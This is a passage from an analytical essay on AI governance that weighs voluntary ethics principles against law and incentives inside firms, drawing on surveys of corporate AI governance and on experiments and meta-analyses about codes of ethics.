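Suppose 100 firms sell hiring software, and a public promise to test it for bias brings a firm $100,000 in extra sales. Thirty careful firms already do most of the testing and can each keep the promise for $50,000. The other 70 would each have to spend $300,000. If nobody checks, all 100 firms make the promise and 70 break it. A buyer who sees the promise learns nothing about whether the firm is careful, because the chance is still 30%.

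Now suppose a regulator fines firms that break the promise, and catches one in ten. A fine of $1.5 million costs a promise-breaker $150,000 on average, which is more than the promise earns. The careless firms withdraw the promise, and buyers can now trust the firms that still make it. But the careless firms do not start testing, because testing would cost them $300,000 and earn them $100,000. Raising the fine won't change that as long as they are free not to make the promise.

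| Situation | What the 30 careful firms do | What the 70 careless firms do |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary promise, no checks | Promise and test | Promise and do not test |
| Voluntary promise, $1.5 million fine for breaking it | Promise and test | Stay silent and do not test |
| Testing required by law, $1.5 million fine | Test | Break the law, since the expected fine is $150,000 |
| Testing required by law, fine above $3 million | Test | Test |

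Keeping an ethics commitment can cost a firm money. Ethics policies can be a particular burden on new and small firms, and some startups may turn away business that conflicts with them, according to Boston University's *Ethics and AI Startups* (2021). Turning away a paying customer is much better evidence of a firm's commitment than publishing principles. Startups that had bad experiences with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, were also more likely to adopt AI ethics policies. This is only a correlation, but it fits the view that law and voluntary guidance support each other, perhaps because firms reuse what they learned while complying.

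American regulators have begun to punish false claims about AI. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a combined $400,000 for misleading statements about their use of AI. That December the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, brought a case that comes closer to ethics washing. IntelliVision had advertised its facial recognition software as free of racial and gender bias. The agency alleged that the company had no evidence for this and had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people, not the millions it claimed. The settlement barred the company from making such claims without reliable testing.

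These cases depend on a statement specific enough to be false. A regulator can check a claim of "zero bias" against test results, but it can do little with "we are committed to fairness". Such enforcement therefore gives companies a reason to keep their principles vague, although staff need specific promises if they want to hold managers to them.

Comparing companies' principles with their AI incidents would be a more direct test, but a simple count of incidents can be misleading. Incident databases rely heavily on press reports, and journalists pay most attention to large companies, which are also more likely to publish principles. Suppose a large firm with principles runs 200 AI systems and has ten reported failures, while a small firm without them runs ten systems and has one. The large firm has ten times as many incidents but half the failure rate. That lower rate might come from a bigger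 testing budget rather than the principles.

### Judging conduct instead of motives

Bad faith is hard to prove, as the private meeting between Ito and Suleyman shows. Companies can also say that their motives are irrelevant. In 2019 Metzinger accused industry of promoting ethical debates to "delay, postpone, avoid" regulation, and criticised the Technical University of Munich for accepting $7.5 million from Facebook for an AI ethics centre. Christoph Lütge, the centre's head, replied that ethics is about the outcome, according to Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019).

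Critics can accept Lütge's standard and still make their case. *How can we know if you are serious* defines ethics washing as signalling a commitment to ethics without acting in line with it, whatever the motive. It judges an ethics office by whether the office has enough influence over other teams that removing it would seriously disrupt the organisation. Google's external AI advisory council, announced in March 2019, would have failed this test. Its members were unpaid, were to meet four times a year and could only give advice. Google dissolved it after nine days of criticism of its membership, and nothing else at the company had to change. The test is harder to apply to a permanent internal office, because outsiders rarely see which projects it has stopped.

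### What law adds

The simplest argument for law is that it applies to firms that would rather do nothing. Voluntary guidance does little where nobody in the company wants to act well, or where the people who do have no influence.

Law can also protect careful firms from being undercut. A supplier who refuses an immoral trade may achieve nothing because someone else will take it, a problem economists call the replacement effect. Dewatripont and Tirole (2022) note that firms and countries use this reasoning to justify selling weapons to dictatorships. In the Pentagon dispute of 2026, Anthropic refused terms that OpenAI, xAI and Google accepted. A legal rule removes the excuse that someone else will take the trade, at least among the suppliers it binds.

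However, in an earlier version of the work, *Incentives and ethics*, more ethical firms tend to have a smaller market share when fees are constrained but a larger one when the market sets them. Law can also favour large companies. Ochigame suggests that some may prefer mild regulation to none because they can more easily pay for specialist compliance teams.

Law also lasts longer than a company's promise. Google could delete its weapons pledge without asking anyone, but no company can repeal a statute. Governments can still weaken enforcement of a law, as happened with American disparate-impact law in 2026. Even then, private plaintiffs and states kept the power to sue, whereas nobody had a comparable power over Google's principles.

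A badly designed law can make matters worse. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it, for example for hospitals. If a regulator sets a low safety standard for the specialist alone, the developer can do less safety work and leave the specialist to bring the product up to the minimum. The final product can then be less safe than with no rule. Stronger standards for both can leave both better off, because each can rely on the other's effort. This is a mathematical model, not a study of real firms, but it is a reason to ask whom a law binds as well as whether there is one.

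Guidelines and law can complement each other, because even a well-designed law needs people to carry it out. Wagner accepts that both can improve behaviour, and asks that ethical commitments have independent oversight and state what happens when they conflict with the law. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, studied how a startup with about ten people in development and related roles prepared for the AI Act. They reduced the relevant articles to 14 requirements and held a workshop where the team worked out how to meet them. The engineers prioritised requirements that helped users or their own work, and saw those meant mainly for verification as box-ticking.

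Jarvers was both a researcher and the company's AI governance officer. The company's products were not high-risk under the Act, so it was preparing for duties that did not yet apply to it. Engineers who expect an inspection might take the verification requirements more seriously, or they might only produce better paperwork.

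## The case that incentives inside the firm decide

The startup's engineers were all preparing for the same law, but they took some of its requirements seriously and saw others as box-ticking. People who think incentives decide would expect this. They argue that an organisation fits any guidance, including law, into the way it already works. A set of principles, a checklist and a statute can all end up as a document somebody files before a launch. In their view, what the firm does depends on who has time for the work, whose bonus depends on it and who can stop a project.

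The people in a firm who decide whether to test a product rarely pay the fines that testing could prevent. Suppose a vendor is about to launch a new version of its hiring software. A bias test would cost $40,000 and remove a 5% chance of a $2 million lawsuit, which is an expected loss of $100,000, so the vendor should run the test. But the product manager gets a $15,000 bonus for launching by the end of the quarter, and the test takes six weeks. Any lawsuit would come years later, when the manager will probably work somewhere else, so the manager skips the test. Doubling the damages would not change that decision unless someone senior responded by rewriting the bonus scheme or letting the tester delay the launch.

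A more testable version of this view is that changing the format of guidance makes little difference while budgets, rewards and authority inside the firm stay the same, and that new formats seldom change those things. This would be wrong if laws or standards regularly led reluctant firms to pay for testing or give testers a veto. A looser version cannot be wrong, because a heavy fine is also an incentive, so the effect of any law that works can be attributed to incentives.

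### Why policies drift away from the work

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave the classic explanation of decoupling in 1977. They argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because outsiders expect them, whether or not the structures help with the work. A large company without a personnel department looks badly run to banks, customers and regulators. Having one gives the company legitimacy, which helps it survive.

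The expected structures often get in the way of the work or conflict with each other. An organisation can deal with this by keeping the structure and letting staff work much as before. It then has a reason to avoid close inspection, which would expose the gap between structure and practice, and people rely on the assumption that everyone else is acting in good faith. Meyer and Rowan remarked that hospitals treat patients rather than cure them. A hospital can easily show outsiders that it treats patients, but it is much harder for it to promise cures.

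The same thing could happen at the hiring vendor without anyone lying. A customer asks for a responsible-AI policy, and the vendor writes one in a week. Testing every release would slow the engineers down, so no manager insists on it. The customer is satisfied with the policy, and nobody calculates the impact ratio because a bad number would be awkward for both companies. Decoupling doesn't require the bad faith that critics of ethics washing often look for.

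### How a policy becomes proof of compliance

Decoupling explains why a firm might have a policy that nobody follows, but not why a court would tolerate that. Lauren Edelman, who studied how American employers responded to civil rights law, offered an answer.

Edelman's account begins with the vagueness of Title VII. An employer in the 1960s could read the whole statute and still not know whether its promotion system was legal.

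Employers responded with visible signs of good faith. They set up equal-opportunity offices, wrote anti-discrimination policies and created internal grievance procedures. Personnel managers and employment lawyers recommended these measures, which gave them more work and status. They told employers that a grievance procedure would help protect them in court, though the courts had so far given little reason to think so.

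As more employers did the same, these structures came to look like what a responsible employer has. Judges, working with the same vague statute, began to treat them as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking how well they worked. In 1998 the Supreme Court gave them formal weight in harassment cases. If a supervisor harasses an employee but doesn't sack or demote them, the employer can defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care to prevent harassment and that the employee unreasonably failed to use its complaints procedure. An employee who kept quiet because colleagues had suffered for complaining can lose on those grounds. This gives other employers more reason to adopt a procedure, whether or not their staff trust it.

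By the end of this process, regulated organisations have helped to decide what the law means. Edelman called this legal endogeneity.

The law professor Ari Waldman found a similar pattern in privacy. Privacy laws require things like "reasonable" security, and companies respond with privacy officers, written policies, training, impact assessments and compliance software from outside vendors. Regulators then tend to look at the records. In 2011, Facebook settled charges by the Federal Trade Commission and agreed to have an outside firm assess its privacy programme every two years. The accounting firm PwC concluded that Facebook's controls were working effectively in the two years to February 2017, the same period in which Facebook learned that an app developer had passed data on millions of users to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The Commission fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019,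 so regulators do not accept paperwork indefinitely, but it took a press scandal before the Commission acted.

Deng and colleagues think similar dynamics may already be emerging in responsible AI. If an employer with a biased hiring tool tells a court about its AI ethics committee, and the judge treats the committee as evidence of care, other employers will set up committees too, but they will have no more reason than before to test their tools for bias.

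The theory applies best to vague laws. An employer can't satisfy a rule that sets a number by appointing a committee, though it may argue that the rule doesn't apply to it. Edelman's evidence is also stronger on what employers adopted and how judges reacted than on how employers treated people, which is much harder to observe. American employers hired and promoted many more women and Black workers in the decades after 1964. The law was only one reason, but compliance cannot have been entirely symbolic.

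### What companies report

If companies' policies and actual work differ in this way, surveys should find many more companies with policies than with working processes behind them. Four recent surveys, which collected their data in quite different ways, allow a rough check.

The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) presents the first results of their AI Company Data Initiative, which covers 2,972 mostly large companies in 11 sectors. A language model recorded only what each company's public documents explicitly stated. Analysts spot-checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries.

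The other three surveys questioned people. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024) surveyed executives at 1,000 organisations in February and March 2024, so its results are now dated. It excluded companies with less than $499 million in annual revenue. *Where Are the AI Governance Roles?* (Frimpong and Botchey, 2026) uses 351 responses to an online questionnaire sent to senior staff at organisations that seemed to be using AI, who were asked to forward it. *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), uses a survey of business leaders that HAI ran with the consultancy McKinsey in 2024 and 2025. That survey has no responses from China. *Can AI governance catch up to innovation?*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that the share of businesses in the same survey with no responsible-AI policy fell from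 24% to 11% in a year.

| Survey | What companies have on paper | What stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO | 43.7% publish an AI strategy | 12.4% report a policy on human oversight of AI; 2.7% report a register of their AI models |
| Reuel and colleagues | 45.5% have an AI ethics board or equivalent; 9% reach the top level for governance structures | 0.8% reach the top level for working safeguards |
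| Frimpong and Botchey | About 61% have at least one formal AI governance role | 16.5% say the most senior role can approve or veto AI systems |
| Stanford HAI | 89% have some responsible-AI policy | Average maturity of 2.3 out of 4, where 3 means all necessary practices are in place |

All four gaps are in the direction Meyer and Rowan would predict. The size of each gap is less certain because it depends on how the researchers measured it.

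The gap looks larger in public documents than it is, since companies publish what outsiders want to read. Investors ask about AI strategy, but hardly anyone outside a company asks to see its list of models. The researchers coded missing information as insufficient, not as a no, and some of the 97% of companies that mention no register surely have one. A better comparison uses companies that already disclose a good deal. Of the 836 that report an AI impact assessment, only 28.7% also report a human-oversight policy, which covers who can step in when a system goes wrong. These companies were willing to describe their safeguards, so leaving out this policy is slightly stronger evidence that they don't have one.

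The scoring in Reuel and colleagues also exaggerates the gap between 9% and 0.8%. Executives rated each governance process on a five-step scale from 0 to 100 points, so a half-built process earned about 50. A safeguard earned 100 points if it was fully in operation and nothing otherwise. A company that had half-finished everything would therefore score about 50 for governance and zero for safeguards. The average safeguard score, around 35, is more informative. It means that companies had fully put in place about a third of the safeguards relevant to the risks they had named. And 88% of the organisations thought that the developers of the underlying models were responsible for mitigating the risks of generative AI. A deployer that believes this has little reason to spend money on its own safeguards.

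Frimpong and Botchey come closest to measuring authority. The most senior AI governance role or committee could approve or veto systems at 58 of the 351 organisations. It was advisory but influential at 113, and at 95 its work was limited to documentation or the respondent called it symbolic. The remaining respondents did not know or gave no usable answer. The paper sorts the organisations into four groups and labels a quarter of them "symbolic governance". That label is misleading, because symbolic compliance in Edelman's sense requires at least a symbolic structure, and two-thirds of the organisations in the group have no formal AI governance role at all.

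In the same paper, respondents rated their own organisation's governance from 1 to 5. The average was 2.94 at organisations with no formal roles and practically no resources for AI governance, and 2.57 at organisations with defined roles, some authority and some staff. A survey that relied on such ratings would have ranked the two groups the wrong way round. Perhaps people who have tried to govern AI are more aware of how much is missing.

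That makes it hard to interpret changes over time. In the Stanford HAI data, average maturity rose from 2.0 to 2.3 between 2024 and 2025, while the share of organisations that rated their response to AI incidents as excellent fell from 28% to 18%. Companies may have become worse at handling incidents as they used more AI, or they may have rated themselves more honestly. Only 8% of organisations reported an incident in either year, but among those, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%.

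Figures for the uptake of a particular framework vary even more. The trade publication ComplexDiscovery reports that 33% of organisations in the Stanford and McKinsey survey named the NIST framework as an influence on their practice in 2025, and 36% named ISO/IEC 42001. In the public documents that the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO examined, only 13% of companies claimed to follow any AI governance framework, and 12% of those cited NIST. (One page of their report gives 28.7% instead of 13%, contradicting its summary.) That is about 1.6% of all the companies, roughly a twentieth of the survey figure. The samples differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the different questions. An executive risks little by saying in a survey that a framework influenced the company, whereas other people can check a public claim to follow it.

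Two details in the public documents count against the idea that format makes no difference. More than half of the companies that claim to follow a framework cite the EU AI Act, a binding rule, and nearly half of those operate outside the EU. So companies at least mention law much more often than the leading voluntary framework. Model registers are also concentrated in finance. Financial companies make up 6% of the sample but 31% of those that report a register, which works out at about 13% of financial companies and 2% of the rest. American bank supervisors told banks to keep an inventory of their models in 2011. These figures cover only what companies publish, but a model register is a working tool, and outside pressure is the most likely reason that banks are ahead.

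### What staff describe

Senior people answered three of the four surveys, and they may not know how their staff use AI. If they don't, their answers mostly describe the policy. In 2026 the Institute of Business Ethics and its partner Acteon interviewed senior leaders in ethics, AI and technology roles about how their organisations help people use generative AI responsibly. According to Cambridge Network's *Why good AI principles don’t always change behaviour*, many of these leaders struggled to see how individuals were using AI, and some recognised that they had no clear way to check. They also described little emphasis on training people to think critically about AI outputs, and some said that adopting AI seemed to matter more than using it responsibly.

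People lower down in the firm have a better view of the work. Deng and colleagues report that more than 120 of the 161 papers they reviewed mention companies ranking responsible-AI work below other AI development. In these papers, product teams set the timeline and budget, and fairness testers have to fit into what is left, so their tests are often superficial. Managers assign engineers' time to building the model, and leaders push back when responsible-AI work would cost money or delay a launch. Some practitioners said that colleagues had chosen other projects for these reasons, and others feared that their own work was turning into box-ticking.

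One early study in the review found that a company had told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for harmful bias. That gives staff a clear incentive not to find problems that nobody outside the company has noticed. A 2023 study found that practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to justify the model. This is easy because fairness metrics conflict, so a firm can publish only the flattering ones without saying anything false.

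The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) describes the same problem from the engineers' side. Alessia Vlasceanu, a computer scientist there, interviewed engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. They could readily identify problems such as unfair automated decisions, and many described safeguards they wanted but felt unable to put in place. Vlasceanu says that in their organisations "raising concerns costs you professionally" and careful testing isn't rewarded. The study calls the result "compliance theatre", in which an organisation signals ethical commitment without consistently acting on it. The leaders in the Institute's interviews are in almost the reverse position, because they have the authority to change things but can't see what needs changing.

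Money also makes a difference. Deng and colleagues find that startups have a harder time than large technology companies supporting this work, because survival comes first. Company disclosures show a similar pattern. In the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO sample, 16.4% of companies worth $50 billion or more report independent AI ethics resources, compared with 6% of the smallest.

The interviews also show what helps people win support inside a company. Teams put more effort into explaining their models once customers visibly asked for it, and practitioners regularly cite regulation, including rules not yet in force, to get money and staff. Appeals to long-term profit and reputation are also common, but many practitioners thought these produced mainly surface-level compliance. Outside demands therefore influence a company only if somebody inside can connect them to a sale or a legal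 risk.

*An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) is a case study of a multinational with more than 50 business units in sectors such as retail and hospitality. It is unusually useful here because the format was constant, with one responsible-AI charter formally applying to every unit. Some units built fairness metrics into their model evaluations, while others looked only at performance. How much the charter mattered depended heavily on internal relationships and on whether a unit had a champion for it. Some teams had the tools but did not know which metrics suited their system.

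The units responded differently to the same charter, so something other than its format must explain the differences. Format may still matter, because no unit received a different one for comparison. A charter with compliance checks, which the central office was still developing in 2024, might have produced more even results. Five of the nine researchers work at the luxury group LVMH, and the team relied on interviews and documents, without access to the systems' code or data.

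All this interview evidence has limits that more interviews would not fix. The figure of 120 out of 161 counts papers, not companies, and includes a paper whether one participant complained or all of them did. Researchers usually ask about challenges, so participants are likely to report them. Staff in most departments would say that theirs deserves more money, and few of these studies compare responsible AI with other work that competes with product launches, such as accessibility or security. The university's announcement of the Manchester study does not give the number of engineers who took part, and Vlasceanu plans a larger survey to test the findings. Deng and colleagues also call for studies inside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, where the pressures may be different.

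### New roles and routines since 2023

The same review provides the strongest evidence against a purely pessimistic reading. Deng and colleagues found that before 2023, individual enthusiasts did most of the responsible-AI work, and they improvised. Some discovered bias by accident, and others arranged tests through casual conversations with colleagues. More recent papers describe engineers, designers, ethics specialists and policy analysts whose job is responsible AI. In these papers, teams look for bias in the data while they are still defining the problem, and companies have turned voluntary guidelines into mandatory checklists and internal audits. Some firms now apply responsible-AI criteria when they buy software.

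The surveys also support this. IAPP reports that AI-specific governance roles grew by 17% in a year in the Stanford and McKinsey data, and that companies moved responsibility for AI governance from their data and analytics teams to dedicated staff.

New roles are weak evidence on their own, since Edelman's theory predicts them too, and equal-opportunity offices also multiplied. Routine testing is better evidence because it is part of the work that the policy is supposed to change. But one study in the review found that fairness testing became habitual especially where employers explicitly supported people in learning and using the tools. That support comes from the managers who matter under the incentives view, so this finding fits both accounts.

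The mix of jobs has changed as well. Donig's *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development* tracks jobs in what the non-profit All Tech Is Human calls responsible technology. Positions focused on ethics, such as AI ethicists and algorithmic auditors, fell from 58% of these jobs in 2021 to 8% in 2025, while technical roles focused on compliance and regulation came to dominate. These figures are shares, but the field would have had to grow more than sevenfold for the number of ethics jobs to stay level, and Donig describes the workforce as having largely evaporated.

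This shift fits Edelman's account, in which compliance professionals turn a vague law into procedures that their employer can live with. Incentives inside the firm are unlikely to explain it alone, because companies would have little need for regulatory specialists without regulation. Law seems to have changed whom companies hire, but whether it changes their products depends partly on what the new staff can refuse. Some researchers have proposed internal boards to review AI systems before launch, modelled on the committees that approve medical research. Deng and colleagues found that such boards are still rare and often lack clear authority, money or a place in the development process.

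## Whether principles and codes change decisions

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports the experiment that Munn cites against AI principles. It tested the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the world's largest computing society, not AI principles. Papers on AI were already citing the result by 2019. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), an evaluation of AI guidelines, uses it to address whether guidelines change what individuals decide. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), a study of AI developers, cites it as showing that the code had done little to change how developers work, but the experiment used a questionnaire, which cannot show that.

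### The ACM experiment

The ACM has had a code since 1972 and describes it as a basis for ethical decision making, a description that McNamara and colleagues set out to test. They first asked a few software researchers about ethical decisions they had faced, but found that people might not remember such decisions or want to discuss them. They instead took dilemmas from a question-and-answer site for programmers and an older study of business students, and tested them on nine graduate students. They preferred dilemmas on which the students disagreed, because a code is unnecessary when the answer is obvious. The final 11 covered subjects such as collecting user data, honesty to customers and reporting wrongdoing.

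The participants were 63 undergraduates, who earned extra course credit, and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience. All of them imagined that they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer, and were randomly assigned one of two descriptions of it. Ninety read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The other 78 read that the ACM code was the backbone, saw a short version of the code and could open the full text. For each dilemma, all participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

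The code made no statistically significant difference in responses to any of the 11 dilemmas, for students or professionals, even after the researchers excluded two students who had barely looked at the page.

In some dilemmas, the code could improve few decisions because most professionals chose well without it. In one, a developer could copy company data to a personal hard drive to carry on working at home, or stay late at the office. About 84% of professionals chose to stay late, whether or not they had seen the code. But the code also didn't help in a dilemma where many professionals chose badly. This one resembled Volkswagen's "Dieselgate" scandal, in which software made diesel cars pollute less whenever it detected an official emissions test. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code, 21 (43%) were willing to write software that evaded a test, compared with 21 of the 56 (38%) who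 had not seen it.

These choices were hypothetical, so they show what people say they would do, and it is easier to refuse an order in a questionnaire than to refuse a manager. But participants read the material only once and answered alone, so the questionnaire also left out one of the main ways a code might work, which is by giving employees something to cite when arguing with colleagues.

The control group also read that the company had strong ethical standards, so the experiment measured only what a written code adds to a general statement about ethics.

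The sample was small too. If the ACM code cut the share of professionals willing to evade the test from 40% to 25%, an impressive result for one page of text, an experiment with about 50 people in each group would detect the difference only about four times in ten. The researchers' correction for running many tests lowers the odds further. They concluded only that they "found no evidence" that the code influences decisions, but the headline of NC State's press release, *Code of Ethics Doesn't Influence Decisions of Software Developers* (2018), left out that caution.

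After the dilemmas, McNamara and colleagues let participants mention any news stories they had recognised, and 19 students named Dieselgate. Unexpectedly, none of the 19 was willing to write the test-evading software, compared with 12 of the other 44 (27%). A gap that large would arise by chance about once in 75 tries. The researchers suggest that comparing a decision with an infamous case may work better than a code. This is plausible because a scandal shows what happens to people who make the wrong choice.

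But knowledge of the story was not randomly assigned, so this could be a selection effect. Students who follow the news may be more cautious in general. And because the question came last, students who had just refused to cheat may have been more likely to think of Volkswagen. Only one of the 105 professionals named the scandal, which had been in the news for years, so the question probably missed many people who knew about it. A proper test would tell a random half of the participants about the scandal.

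Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with an AI guideline. The closest study, *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice* (Vakkuri and Kemell, 2019), had developers use RESOLVEDD, a decision method from business ethics. The developers showed more responsibility, even though they had no motivation of their own to use the method. This is encouraging, but they had a method to work through, so the result is little evidence of what a bare list of values would do. A later experiment with reminders and technical advice was also closer to a test of checklists than of values.

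### Seventy-nine studies of business codes

Companies had codes of conduct long before they had AI principles, and researchers have studied those codes far more. *The Effectiveness of Business Codes* (Kaptein and Schwartz, 2008) reviewed 79 studies. About 35% found that codes were effective, 16% found a weak effect, 33% found no significant effect and 14% had mixed results. One study found that codes could do harm. As a director at the accounting firm KPMG, Kaptein had helped more than 40 companies write codes, so he had an interest in finding that they work, but the review is critical of the surveys most favourable to codes.

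Results can vary like this even if codes always have the same effect. If a code cut the share of employees who would cheat from 40% to 30%, and many research teams each compared 50 people who had the code with 50 who didn't, fewer than one team in five would find a significant improvement. About one in seven would find more cheating in the group with the code. The rest would report nothing conclusive, and a reviewer who counted the verdicts would think the findings conflicted.

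Weak methods also push results in opposite directions. About 61% of the studies asked people how they perceived practice, and those people often had a reason to be positive. In one survey, 91% of managers were satisfied with their own company's code. Studies of students tend to be more negative, perhaps because many measure decisions made minutes after a first reading, as the ACM experiment did.

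Comparing companies with and without codes can hide a real benefit, because a company in legal trouble has an extra reason to adopt a code. One researcher looked at the civil actions that four federal agencies had brought against American manufacturers, and found a slight but not significant link between codes and lawful behaviour. Researchers also define codes differently, with some counting a page of values and others meaning detailed rules. They look for different results too, from less fraud to a better reputation.

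Only four of the 79 studies used relatively objective records. In one, Kaptein and a colleague found that damage to company vehicles at Schiphol Airport in the Netherlands fell by 25% within six months of a new code. The study had no comparison airport, so the fall could have many causes.

### How large the effect is

Combining the sizes of the effects that studies find is better than counting their verdicts. *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime* (Schell-Busey, 2009) combined the effect sizes from 36 studies published before 2004. It left out studies of professional codes such as the ACM's, so its evidence is separate from the evidence on those codes.

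The meta-analysis measured the gap between people with and without a code in standard deviations, a measure of how much people vary. For individuals, the average gap was 0.19 for ethical judgements (whether they think an act is wrong), 0.28 for intentions and 0.20 for behaviour. For companies' behaviour, reported mostly by their employees, it was 0.17. All four gaps were small but statistically significant. With a gap of 0.20, the average person with a code behaves more ethically than 58% of people without one.

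On the Dieselgate question, an effect of that size would cut the share of people willing to cheat from 40% to about 33%. An experiment would need roughly 640 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that change. McNamara and colleagues had 49 professionals in one group and 56 in the other, so their experiment would usually miss an effect this small, and its result does not conflict with the meta-analysis.

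The average of 0.20 may still be too high. Only three of the eight results for individual behaviour came from laboratory experiments, and their combined effect was 0.11, which was not statistically significant. Schell-Busey also found no unpublished studies to include, and journals are more likely to publish positive results.

Judgements showed the opposite pattern. In the three studies that assigned codes at random, codes had an effect of 0.49 on what people judged to be wrong, compared with 0.08 in the rest. Three studies is very few, and Schell-Busey warns that some of these comparisons could be significant by chance. But taken at face value, the experiments suggest that a code changes people's opinions of an act more than it changes whether they do it.

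### What surrounds the code

Kaptein later studied why some codes do better than others. The working-paper version, *From Symbolic to Substantive Documents* (Kaptein, 2009), describes a survey of 2,390 employees of American organisations with more than 200 staff. The employees reported how often in the past year they had seen or known first-hand of colleagues doing things like making false promises to customers or offering improper gifts. They also answered questions about their employer's code. Kaptein then added the answers about the code to a statistical model one step at a time, to see how much of the variation in reported misconduct each step explained.

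| What the model includes | Variation in reported misconduct it explains |
|---|---|
| Age, gender, workplace and rank | 0.5% |
| Also whether a code exists | 2.4% |
| Also how often the company communicates the code | 5.1% |
| Also how accessible, clear and useful that communication is | 16.0% |
| Also how many issues the code covers | 17.7% |
| Also the conduct of senior and local managers | 30.9% |

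In the published version of *Toward Effective Codes* (Kaptein, 2011), the full model explains 32% of the variation in misconduct, but having a code explains very little on its own. Local managers had the strongest link with misconduct, about twice as strong as senior managers' in the full model.

"Explains 32%" means that about a third of the variation in employees' reports of misconduct goes together with differences in their other answers, not that a good code with good managers would cut misconduct by 32%. The steps also overlap, so how much each one adds depends on the order in which they are entered. The number of issues a code covers adds 1.7 percentage points in the table, but it added 10.5 when Kaptein entered it straight after the existence of a code.

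The managers' share needs the most caution, because the questions were hardly about the code. Employees said whether their managers set reasonable goals, were approachable and would never authorise illegal conduct, which they could do at a company with no code. People who have just seen a colleague cheat will also probably rate their managers poorly. The result may mostly show that decent workplaces have less misconduct.

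Schell-Busey's results point to the same problem. In surveys, employees who thought top managers supported ethics also reported better conduct by their company, with a correlation of 0.23. But in experiments that randomly told some participants about top management's support, the effects on judgements and intentions were close to zero (0.02 and 0.01). Schell-Busey thinks the experiments' yes-or-no version of support is too crude, because managers can support a code to different degrees. Reading a sentence about management in an invented scenario is also a poor substitute for working under real managers.

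After Kaptein controlled for managers, communication and content, employees whose companies had a code reported slightly more misconduct than those whose companies did not. So did employees whose companies communicated about their code more often. Perhaps companies in trouble write codes and send reminders, or perhaps staff become cynical when managers promote a code they don't follow themselves. In a 1994 American survey, codes alone were similarly associated with worse perceptions of ethics at work, while codes combined with training and an ethics office were associated with better ones.

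This evidence fits the view that conditions inside the firm matter more than the document, but does not prove it. The evidence also applies imperfectly to AI. Company codes deal largely with bribery, fraud and false promises, which most employees already know are wrong. AI principles deal with questions such as which measure of fairness a lender should use, where a well-meaning engineer may not know what the principle requires. Employees who break a company code may also lose their jobs, whereas few AI principles set out a penalty. In one of the older laboratory studies, a code affected decisions only when it came with sanctions. An effect of 0.2 is therefore probably closer to the most that AI principles can achieve alone than to their usual effect.

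### What principles do achieve

Principles have a better record of making people aware of a problem than of changing their decisions. The developers studied in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* thought ethics was important in principle but detached from their work. They thought of harm mainly as physical injury and ignored the social and emotional effects of their systems.

Deng and colleagues report that awareness has grown since then, even among people outside specialist roles. The practitioners whom the researcher Emmanuelle Vaast interviewed in both 2020 and 2023 noticed this growth, regardless of their experience with responsible-AI work. In at least four other recent interview studies, practitioners said their own awareness had grown since they started working on AI.

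Principles have had some effect on practitioners' awareness of AI ethics, and the clearest case is Australia. Pant and colleagues (2024) found that the Australian Government's AI Ethics Principles had shaped practitioners' awareness. Other studies of Australians linked the same document to their awareness of fairness, transparency, accountability and contestability (people's ability to challenge a system's decisions). The principles reached people who build AI even though they were voluntary and carried no penalties. The government has since changed the format of its guidance. However, the practitioners were describing where their own ideas came from, and they can't know what they would have thought without the principles.

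American and British practitioners often named company policies and public debate as influences. Europeans were more consistently aware of the issues than other groups, and frequently cited EU law, especially the GDPR. Four surveys in the review asked practitioners to rank their concerns, and privacy came first in all four. Two of them ranked fairness and transparency fairly high, and the other two ranked them lower. Legislators had also done more on privacy than on any other subject. Principles may be enough to make people aware of an issue, but law appears to do so more reliably.

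Awareness is still the lowest of the four levels of change, because people can have it without the skill, the will or the power to act on it. More than 120 of the 161 papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed found that practitioners lacked expertise or training, even when responsible AI was part of their job. In one study, practitioners who recognised that sex was a sensitive attribute tried to remove bias by deleting it from the data. The employer with the hiring tool could do the same, believe it had dealt with sex discrimination, and still pass only 28% of women, for example because the software marks down career breaks.

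In the ACM experiment, 100 of the 105 professionals said that ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important for success in an organisation, yet 42 were willing to write the test-evading software. Some Volkswagen engineers were aware of the problem and willing to object, and they raised their concerns with management. They did not go to the authorities, and the software stayed in the cars. By September 2017 the scandal had cost the company $30 billion.

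## Whether checklists and detailed instructions change the work

An engineer who deletes the sex column from a set of job applications probably accepts that fairness matters but does not know how to achieve it. Detailed instructions should help that engineer more than a list of values would. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, tested whether they do in an experiment with about 400 machine-learning engineers. The engineers had to write working code, whereas participants in the ACM code experiment answered a questionnaire.

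### A reminder and a technical paper

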